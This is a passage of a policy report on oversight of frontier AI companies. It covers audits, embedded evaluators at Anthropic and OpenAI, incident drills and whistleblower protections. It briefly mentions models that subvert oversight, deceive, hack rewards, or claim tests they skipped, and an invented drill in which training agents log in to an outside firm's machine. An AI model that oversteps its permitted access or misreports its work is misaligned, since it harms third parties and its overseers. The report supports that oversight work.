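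Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%. The gap between the median and this best-practice score was widest in risk governance, which covers who decides, who checks and what the company discloses. The median there was 20%, and the best-practice score was 75%.

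Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance has the highest ceiling because companies can adopt practices from other industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk don't exist yet. If so, the low scores on governance are harder to excuse. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, and only Anthropic documented a similar post.

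These scores are based on what companies have written. A company gets a zero if it never mentions its auditors, however diligent they are, and gets credit for promising audits even if it skips them. The study also records only whether a commitment is present, regardless of its quality, and many scores involve judgment. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper that shares an author, Siméon Campos, with the study, so a company could reasonably dispute some of the criteria.

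The law may also encourage vagueness, because California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. That gives their lawyers a reason to prefer "may consider" to "will". OpenAI, for instance, lists ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, among the influences on its framework for legal compliance. The standard calls for internal audits, but outsiders can learn little from the citation about whether an auditor has examined a training run.

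### What an outside auditor would examine

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give outside auditors two jobs. The first is to verify what a company claims about its safety and security. The second is to judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. An audit should cover four risks:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks;
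- unintended behaviour by the AI system;
- theft of models or user data;
- wider social effects, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm.

The paper proposes auditing the whole company, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside has used it. Auditors would examine computing hardware, internal deployment and safety decisions as well as the model. They would need access to training processes, the model's internal workings, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and staff. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. The board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

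Auditors need more access if they want to be more certain of their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which describes the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 2 requires more confidential information, less trust in the company's statements and a view of the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

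Some of the authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which assess AI companies and would gain from a larger market for such assessments. Their admission that nobody can yet deliver the two highest levels makes them more credible.

Even with perfect access, evaluators would have trouble generalising from their tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very hard to ensure that test results tell anyone much beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, adds that results become noisier as testers move from single models to groups of agents. These limits strengthen the case for auditing the organisation too, because an auditor can reliably establish whether someone approved a training run before it began, even if no one can reliably predict whether a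 model will behave well next year.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company for weeks or months, with nearly the same access as an employee. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing AI development in which he committed the company to having embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence".

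According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the private negotiations said that as late as 5 October OpenAI and Anthropic were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from serving at two companies at once. OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic said the account didn't match all its discussions, but acknowledged that it reserved the right to approve reports by firms it had not worked with before.

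In September, Anthropic made an odd first choice of evaluator: the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the evaluators were to observe models during training, speak to employees and verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. But Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it could lose a valuable partner if it wrote a harsh report.

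Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, is stronger. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted content.

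Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Architecture is the most important exclusion because a model's design can affect how easy it is to monitor. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because METR may also work for its competitors, but generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it.

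Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in that tier with a review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider widening SecureBio's rights afterwards. A trial period is understandable, but it means that an evaluator must satisfy the company it is judging before it can get wider rights.

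Clubic adds that Anthropic compares the scheme to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, while conceding that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a separate task.

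| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One run only; a wider assessment of monitoring awaits agreement |
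| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; a longer follow-up planned for early 2027 |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering the assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. This is more access than most outside testers get, but well short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's task was narrower than the assessment METR had proposed. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilots as much more restrictive than the pledge.

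The limits on speech differ between assessors. Apollo Research can publish unfavourable findings, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain publicly what Apollo could not examine as essential. But Mother Jones reports that OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may speak to. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The public could therefore learn of an employee's warning only through a note that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement.

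Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes on-site work to find out how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although outsiders have the fewest other ways to learn about those models.

The biggest omission, which thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is that none of the four tasks is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He welcomes the pilots and the choice of assessors, but considers Goodfire's part closer to contract work. He also relays objections from three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, who think the terms make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants. They have a grievance, but they also know how the company works with outsiders because they were closely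 involved in METR's review of the Hugging Face incident.

METR's position at Anthropic looks close to assurance level 2, as Brundage and colleagues define it, because it covers the company's practices as well as its models. OpenAI's pilots look more like level 1 with unusually good access. OpenAI calls them a first phase, so it will be fairer to judge OpenAI on whether the next phase covers the company's own conduct.

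### Which checks are binding

In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary and loosely worded. OpenAI says its November pilots support its commitments under the accord, though the pilots mostly examine models rather than safety practices.

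| Measure | What it involves | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, commitment 8 | Assigning responsibility for checking how the company manages systemic risk, and reporting results to the board | Companies choose whether to sign; the EU AI Act behind it is binding |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Yes, from 2028 |
| California's auditor registry | A public register of AI auditors | A register alone creates no duty to undergo an audit |
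| White House accord | Monitoring, and assessment by an outside auditor or evaluator | No |
| Embedded evaluator pledges | Outsiders working inside Anthropic and OpenAI | No, though signed contracts bind the parties |

The European commitment comes closest to requiring the three lines model. Gomez and colleagues explain that a company signing the Code must define and document who is responsible for assessing how it handles systemic risk, and must report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The company does not have to create an audit department or hire anyone from outside. Signing is one way to show compliance with the EU AI Act, and companies that do not sign must show it another way.

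Illinois is the only one of these jurisdictions to require an annual audit, and its 2028 start leaves time to train auditors. But a legal duty to hire an auditor also creates demand for lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the firms that audit American listed companies. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for an auditor who will ask less of it.

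## Staff training and incident drills

An auditor can establish that a company has a procedure for halting a training run, but the people on duty have to use it in time. They need to notice that something is wrong, know whom to call, and be willing to stop expensive work before they know everything that has happened. Staff training teaches them what to do, and drills let them practise it.

### What each group needs to be able to do

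Every employee needs ordinary security habits, such as protecting passwords and recognising attempts to trick them into giving up access. Employees at a frontier AI company also need to recognise odd behaviour by a model. Someone who uses an internal model to write code may be the first to see it change files outside the task, or claim to have run a test that it skipped. Many people would probably fix the problem without reporting it, but OpenAI counts "employee escalation" among the ways it may detect an AI safety incident. Employees often can't tell a routine bug from an early sign of misalignment, so training should encourage them to report doubtful cases and let specialists classify them. Concerns about managers' decisions need separate, protected channels.

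Researchers who run training and evaluations decide what an agent may access and how long it works unsupervised. They need to set the limits of a task before it starts, know which credentials the agents hold, and be able to stop a run themselves. Australian government guidance of November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, tells organisations that test models' hacking abilities to try out their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test. It also tells testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. A researcher who has told an agent to stay off the internet still has to check that it can't connect. Because reward hacking can look like success, researchers also have to be ready to stop an experiment that seems to be going well.

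The engineers on call have to judge an alert, stop the agents involved, cancel credentials and save the records that investigators will need. Saul (2026), who heads Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, wants responders to prepare by listing every account and key that an AI system can use, tracing where its data goes, writing down how it tends to fail, and drawing a decision tree for containment. The tree sets out what staff can isolate without breaking a live service, and what could happen if they do nothing. Saul thinks the teams that respond well are those that "did the governance work when it was boring", and that they are no faster than others. This is a practitioner's judgment, but tired engineers will find it easier to follow a prepared decision tree than to work out the steps during an incident.

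Executives may have to halt very expensive work based on a report from an engineer they have never met. They need to know what they may decide alone and who decides when they can't be reached, but they don't need to be able to read logs. They should also know what to ask, such as how many other agents have the same access and what the company would lose by pausing until morning. Executives also decide when to restart. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that, under the October 2026 US guidance, a company should start or resume a run only when its leadership is satisfied with the risk.

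### What OpenAI discloses about training

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework contains one explicit commitment on training: "Personnel (employees and contractors) are screened and subject to regular training." It appears in a table of security measures under insider threats (people who misuse their access), so the training is probably more about protecting secrets than about recognising a misbehaving model. OpenAI does not describe the content, define "regular" or give any measure of whether the training works.

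Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI writes that its security programme "promotes security awareness across the organization". OpenAI also has teams that investigate and contain AI safety incidents, and a plan for assessing severity and deciding whom to notify. The framework doesn't mention drills of that plan. OpenAI does commit to testing its security controls, including through simulated attacks, but those tests could all concern human intruders.

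OpenAI may well train its staff more thoroughly than its framework describes, since the framework is a public summary and a company has good reason to keep detailed response plans from attackers. It could still publish simple figures without helping them, such as the share of on-call staff who took part in a drill in the past year, or the typical time from an alert to a halt. The low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave twelve companies for risk governance suggest that vague commitments are common in this field.

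### What the law and official guidance ask for

Measure 8.3 of the European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) commits signatories to promoting a "healthy risk culture". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists some of the Commission's examples: leaders set the tone, incentives and independence discourage staff from taking excessive risks and help them assess models without bias, and employees use internal reporting channels that managers respond to.

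Culture affects whether training works, because an engineer who expects a reprimand for a false alarm will hesitate to raise the alarm, whatever she learned in training. But a company could follow all of these examples without holding a drill. METR's (2025) template for a safety framework has separate headings for risk culture and readiness to respond to serious incidents. OpenAI's framework, which also serves as its public summary for the Code, has a section on incident response but none on risk culture.

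From 2 August 2026, the Commission can enforce the law behind the voluntary Code, including by requesting information and recalling models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Even with those powers, officials would find it much easier to check whether a company held a drill than whether its culture is healthy.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act places a binding but light AI literacy duty on providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. A frontier AI company whose employees use its own systems is likely to be both. The original article required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient AI literacy. EU legislators softened this requirement in Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026) shows the regulation's changes marked up in the text of the Act.

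The new wording was a compromise between national governments, which had wanted a purely voluntary provision when negotiating through the Council, and the European Parliament, which preferred a more prescriptive one. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) describes it as a binding "obligation of means", under which companies must take measures to support literacy but the law does not prescribe the result. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that companies need not guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level.

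The amended duty took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), it covers staff and other people who operate AI systems on a company's behalf, so a company can't leave out contractors who do this work. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that the company must consider people's technical knowledge, so a lawyer and a research engineer may need different courses. But a company could probably satisfy Article 4 with lessons on how AI systems work and where they go wrong, without teaching anyone to halt a training run.

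The second practice in the US guidance *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) concerns the readiness of the organisation and its staff. It calls for companies to "run drills and simulations" that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting, but does not specify how often to run them, who should take part or what counts as passing. Companies should also agree in advance how to score the severity of incidents, and create a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them.

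This guidance is voluntary as well, though lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect it to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. A company that had never held a drill might then find it harder to defend its conduct after an incident. NIST's older catalogue of security controls, which STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* reproduces, already calls for simulated events in incident response training for systems in its "high" baseline. The stated purpose is for people to understand their responsibilities and know what specific actions to take in a crisis.

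Detailed advice for AI teams is harder to find. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), an industry framework, devotes less than a page to team assessment and training.

### How a tabletop exercise and a live drill run

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an invented emergency. A facilitator describes the situation, asks each team what it would do, and then makes the situation worse. Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* draws on interviews with several professionals who run these exercises. Howard Foard of the consulting firm Booz Allen begins by asking clients which weakness they want to test, and sets separate aims for different groups. The technical team might practise its written procedures and note every step it has to improvise. Executives might practise deciding whether to pay a ransom, weighing the legal, financial and reputational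 consequences. At a frontier AI company, they could practise deciding whether to halt a training run.

Brian Donohue, a security researcher, warns that companies that run exercises with no clear aim "end up just kind of playing infosec [information security] Dungeons and Dragons". The organisers should decide in advance how to judge the result, for example by response time or by whether the warning reached the right person. During the exercise, the facilitator introduces obstacles such as a failed tool, a deadline or, in one consultant's example, a chief information officer stuck in a lift.

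Tabletop exercises take little time. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) describes a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system. An exercise of that length can reveal that two managers each thought the other was in charge, but it doesn't test whether a shutdown command works, because participants only describe what they would do.

A live drill tests people and equipment directly. At a frontier AI company, a few organisers could run a harmless program that imitates a misbehaving agent inside a sealed environment, without warning the staff on call. They would time the monitor's alert and the engineers' response, and check that the stop command reached every machine. They would also need a way to call off the drill, and someone to make sure that nobody reported it to customers or the authorities as real. Using a real AI agent would make the drill more realistic but riskier.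 NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies testing their controls to use AI systems as attackers only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has held a series of tabletop exercises on AI incidents with some frontier AI companies. The first brought more than 50 experts to a Microsoft site in Virginia, SecurityWeek reported. Cisco, whose representative attended one of the exercises, lists OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft among the participants, along with the FBI and the NSA. In the second exercise, AI companies and infrastructure operators tried out a draft playbook for working together, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

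The first exercise's definition of an incident was close to the one in US cybersecurity law, so it did not clearly cover agents that exceed their operator's limits without being told to. Participants at NIST's workshop in May 2026 did discuss tabletop exercises about agent failures, ExecutiveGov reports. NIST has since suggested tabletop exercises as one activity for a new group of incident specialists, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

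### An invented exercise, from first alert to halt

Suppose a company wants to know how quickly it could halt a large training run at night. The agents in the run write and test software, and may contact an outside server only if the security team has approved it. In a drill, the facilitator gives each participant a card with the facts they would have at that point, and moves a fictional clock forward by as long as people say each step would take.

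| Time | Event | What the participant knows |
|---|---|---|
| 20:50 | A small software firm emails the company's support address about strange logins | The support clerk knows about the complaint, but not that the company's agents could be responsible |
| 21:40 | A monitor flags one agent for contacting an outside server | The on-call engineer knows the server's address, but not whether anyone approved the connection |
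| 21:50 | The engineer stops that agent and phones the researcher in charge | The researcher knows that she got approval for a software download last week, and assumes this is it |
| 22:15 | A security analyst finds that the approval covers another server and that the agent logged in to the software firm's machine; she recommends halting the whole run | The analyst knows that hundreds of other agents have the same access, but not whether any of them used it |
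| 22:20 | The engineer tries to phone the executive who can halt the run, and the facilitator announces that he is on a flight | The engineer doesn't know who his deputy is |
| 22:40 | The engineer reaches another executive, who asks what a pause would cost | The executive knows the planned launch date, but not whether she has the authority to halt the run |
| 22:55 | The executive halts the run | She knows of one confirmed login and has a rough estimate of the cost, but no idea how many agents are involved |

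The halt comes 75 minutes after the first alert, and the company spends 40 of those minutes finding someone who will act on the analyst's recommendation. The monitoring team might count the exercise as a success because its alert worked, but the software firm would reasonably see it as a failure. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?*, an opinion piece about government networks, describes a similar problem in which an analyst detects an intruder but doesn't know who can approve disabling the account.

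The on-call engineer should be able to halt any run for a few hours on written grounds, with an executive's approval required to restart it. This fits the US guidance, which calls for leaders to be satisfied before work resumes but doesn't reserve the decision to stop for them. Researchers could fairly object that false alarms would waste costly computing time, and that an engineer who halts two runs unnecessarily may hesitate over the third. The company would have to track how often that happened. But a run that regularly saves its progress can usually continue after a pause, while nobody can undo an intrusion into another firm's systems.

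The exercise would also reveal smaller faults. The engineer had no list of approved connections, so he asked the researcher, who had an innocent explanation ready and an interest in keeping the run going. The software firm's complaint arrived 50 minutes before the first alert but sat in the support queue because nobody had told the clerk to forward such messages. Nobody had worked out in advance what a pause would cost. As the FedScoop piece recommends, each fault should lead to a specific correction, with someone responsible for making it. The company could then run a live drill to see whether the corrections work and whether people answer their phones as quickly as they said they would.

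### Evidence that preparation helps

CISA ran test attacks on the networks of two critical infrastructure organisations at their request, and the results give some idea of how much readiness can vary. Bennet (2026), in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*, reports that at the first, CISA's team broke into several workstations, gained wider privileges and moved to other systems without the security staff flagging it. At the second, the staff caught and isolated the initial attempt. CISA's team then had to proceed as if it had already broken in, and the staff still intercepted part of what it did.

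CISA concluded that effective processes and communication matter for early detection. That is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for training in particular, because with only two organisations the effect of training can't be separated from that of better tools, more staff or luck. The tests are more useful as a model for measuring readiness, since they recorded whether defenders stopped an attack and did not rely on the defenders' own opinion.

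Experts also see some value in preparation. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and specialists, who ranked possible AI security projects. Incident response frameworks and playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness but did not make the top ten for importance. The experts seem to have considered playbooks a low-cost improvement, but less important than other work, such as sharing information about incidents. These rankings are judgments about priorities and don't measure how much faster a prepared team responds.

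Frontier AI companies can borrow some habits from the emergency drills of airline pilots and hospital teams, such as giving each person a clear role and discussing mistakes afterwards. The technical content of those drills transfers less well. A pilot can practise an engine failure on a simulator of an aircraft that will change little for years, whereas an AI company may replace its models several times a year, and its next incident may involve behaviour that nobody thought to rehearse. Drills should therefore vary, and staff should use them to practise general skills that stay useful when the model changes, such as finding the person with authority.

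MeriTalk reports that participants in the NIST workshop warned of agent failures that may unfold faster than human responders can react. If an agent can do serious damage in two minutes, cutting the time to a human decision from 75 minutes to 15 won't prevent it. Automatic controls would have to stop the agent first, and staff would mainly need to practise checking that the stop worked, looking for other affected agents and deciding whether to restart.

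A frontier AI company could measure the benefit of drills by randomly assigning on-call teams to monthly drills or to written instructions alone, then giving every team the same unannounced test. The most useful measures would be the time from alert to halt, the share of affected agents each team found, and the number of false alarms. Counting false alarms matters because a team that halted everything would score well on the other two measures. One company may have too few teams for a clear answer, but several could run the same test and pool their results.

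## How employees raise safety concerns

An engineer who sees an agent misbehave can alert the on-call team. Objecting to a decision is harder. For example, a researcher who thinks the tests don't justify a launch that a manager has approved may have to take her objection to someone more senior, and may fear for her job if she does. The largest American companies have procedures for raising such concerns, and California and the European Union protect some of the people who raise them.

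### Following a concern through OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that the company's products, models or services could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. A concern can qualify even if nobody has broken a rule. OpenAI's examples include weak monitoring, gaps in launch procedures, new risks from a model's capabilities, and failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework. Good faith means a reasonable belief that the concern needs more attention, so the policy still protects an employee who turns out to be wrong.

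Suppose an OpenAI researcher believes that the tests of a new model missed a dangerous ability. OpenAI would prefer her to raise this in ordinary discussions first, because judging such a concern takes a lot of context. But she can go to the Compliance team at any time, or report the concern, anonymously if she wishes, through the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages. OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify her, and Compliance can ask her questions through the same system. In a small team, though, colleagues may guess who wrote a report from its technical detail.

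Compliance then reviews the concern with experts on the subject. They may conclude that the right people are already dealing with it, or pass it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI writes that this review is "not considered a formal investigation". Reports of misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, follow a more clearly defined procedure.

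| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers ask | Did someone break a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
| Who handles it | Usually an investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance, with subject experts |
| Acknowledgement | Within 2 business days, as a target | No stated target |
| Progress | An update within 30 days, barring exceptional circumstances | Notice when the review ends |
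| Later check for retaliation | Possible after 30–45 days, for some types of report | None stated |

Some events could be reported either as safety concerns or as misconduct. Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework is on the list of safety concerns, but an intentional breach of OpenAI's AI safety policies counts as misconduct. A researcher who thinks managers knowingly skipped a required test would do better to report it as misconduct, because the report should then get an investigator and a deadline.

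A lighter review is reasonable for honest disagreements, where there may be no wrongdoer to find, but it mainly checks whether procedure was followed. If the right executives knew about a risk and accepted it, Compliance can close the matter even if their judgment was poor. Compliance also decides whether to tell the board committee. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that staff can report to a board member or committee, but the policy's lists of channels include neither.

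OpenAI prohibits retaliation, including dismissal, demotion and subtler treatment such as isolating someone. Employees who retaliate can lose their jobs. OpenAI reasonably excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition, but a manager who gave a bad review in retaliation would presumably describe it in those words.

OpenAI's policy also lets staff report to outside authorities without telling the company. These include Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general, to whom staff can report "potentially catastrophic safety issues". The policy does not similarly allow staff to talk to journalists or outside researchers, except where EU law requires it.

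### Anthropic and Meta

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) recorded that Anthropic had no public whistleblower policy. Anthropic published one the next month. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which tracks how AI companies treat insiders' reports, called it partial in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The published policy covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, while Anthropic keeps its policy on other violations internal. In February 2026, the company added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help employees who have doubts but don't want to accuse anyone.

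A channel for reporting breaches covers only violations of existing rules. Anthropic has weakened its promise to pause, so employees can no longer report a decision not to pause in a close race as noncompliance. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its reporting channel also covers credible safety concerns that involve no specific policy violation, but outsiders cannot read the internal document to see how.

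Anthropic answered that it protects former employees and covers concerns about misleading statements to regulators or evaluators about AI capabilities. OpenAI selected neither answer. OpenAI publishes deadlines for at least some reports, but the Institute found no published deadlines for Anthropic.

Meta keeps its full whistleblower policy private and summarises it in a code of conduct. It is also developing a procedure for reports that the company has broken its AI safety framework or created a specific and substantial danger to the public. Staff would be able to report anonymously, but all reports would end up with the internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, so a researcher's concern about a model might go to the executive responsible for it.

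The Institute scored nine companies' policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 measures. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0, and the other four averaged 0.5 or less. The gaps among the top three seem too small to mean much. At least one score also looks wrong, because OpenAI got zero for anonymous two-way reporting, which its policy describes.

### The 2024 dispute over leaving OpenAI

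The public learned in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. A researcher who resigned over safety could therefore have to choose between keeping her equity and warning the public. Sam Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the terms. In June, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about AI risks. In July, Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements.

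OpenAI now says it has no non-disparagement clauses in its employment or separation agreements, except where both sides have agreed not to disparage each other. Its confidentiality clauses remain and can limit what people say in public, with exceptions for reports inside the company and to regulators. A former employee can therefore call OpenAI reckless but may be unable to publish the evidence.

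Meta still enforces a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former director of global public policy. According to the Future of Life Institute, an emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting her memoir and exposes her to a $50,000 fine for each breach. The dispute isn't about frontier AI, but it may discourage Meta's AI researchers from raising safety concerns publicly.

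### When nobody has broken the law

The 2024 letter pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried its signatories were unregulated. This remains the main difficulty. A company might use a deceptive model internally, or release one after a week of testing when its researchers wanted two months, without breaking any law. A general whistleblower statute might then not cover an employee who warned the authorities.

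California's SB 53 partly solves this. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the law protects employees who report to the authorities that a developer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even without a violation. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for the same concerns and give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. OpenAI's policy promises only a notice at the end of a safety review, so the company would have to do more than that for concerns that meet the legal test. Illinois has matching provisions in SB 315.

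SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, the events that developers must report to the state. This clearly includes safety researchers, but it may exclude a product engineer who comes across evidence of such a risk by chance. Contractors also have weak protection. The threshold of catastrophic risk excludes many serious problems, such as a model that misreports its work in ways that could plausibly cause moderate harm.

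A company's published safety framework can widen the protection for employees, because breaking the framework can violate the act. If the framework requires a test and managers skip it, an employee can report that as a violation. Vague wording, such as a statement that the company "may consider" the test, weakens the position of regulators and of employees, who must then argue that the danger is catastrophic.

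EU Directive 2019/1937 protects people who report potential breaches of EU law. It covers current and former employees, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and those who help someone report, as OpenAI explains in an annex for its European staff. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a warning that a company has ignored such a risk may count as a report of a breach.

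The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, but only if she has already reported the matter without getting appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public or that going to an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. OpenAI's annex for Ireland adds gross mismanagement and actions that endanger health or safety to the wrongdoing that staff can report, which could cover some dangerous decisions that break no specific rule.

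The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that these workers could report security lapses that might allow theft of AI technology, breaches of federal law, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. The last category would cover much of the lawful but dangerous conduct that general statutes miss, even if the danger is not catastrophic.

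In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. It was still pending in early November. Democrats then won both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) says that Congress's approach to AI is unclear and that states may move faster. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, though support from both parties should help them.

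### Confidentiality and three dismissals

OpenAI (2026) distinguishes between raising a concern and revealing trade secrets. It prohibits current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and cites the technology's implications for US national security. Espionage is a real threat. In October 2026, federal agents arrested a former OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. An employee who decides alone which secrets are safe to publish could unintentionally help a competitor or a foreign government.

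Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that staff should object loudly and sometimes resign and speak in public. He thinks that companies respond partly because they fear losing talented people, and that governments may act too slowly. Much of what the public needs to know, such as whether a company skipped a test or overruled its safety team, would be of little use to a spy because it reveals almost nothing about how to build the model.

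Some safety concerns can't be explained without revealing confidential information. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had raised concerns inside the company about new model designs that could speed up progress but make AI systems harder to understand or control. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected them of leaking information about its designs to an outside safety researcher. A week before the firings, security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to that person to disappear.

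OpenAI says that the researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for speaking out. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that they believe the company punished them for being outspoken about safety.

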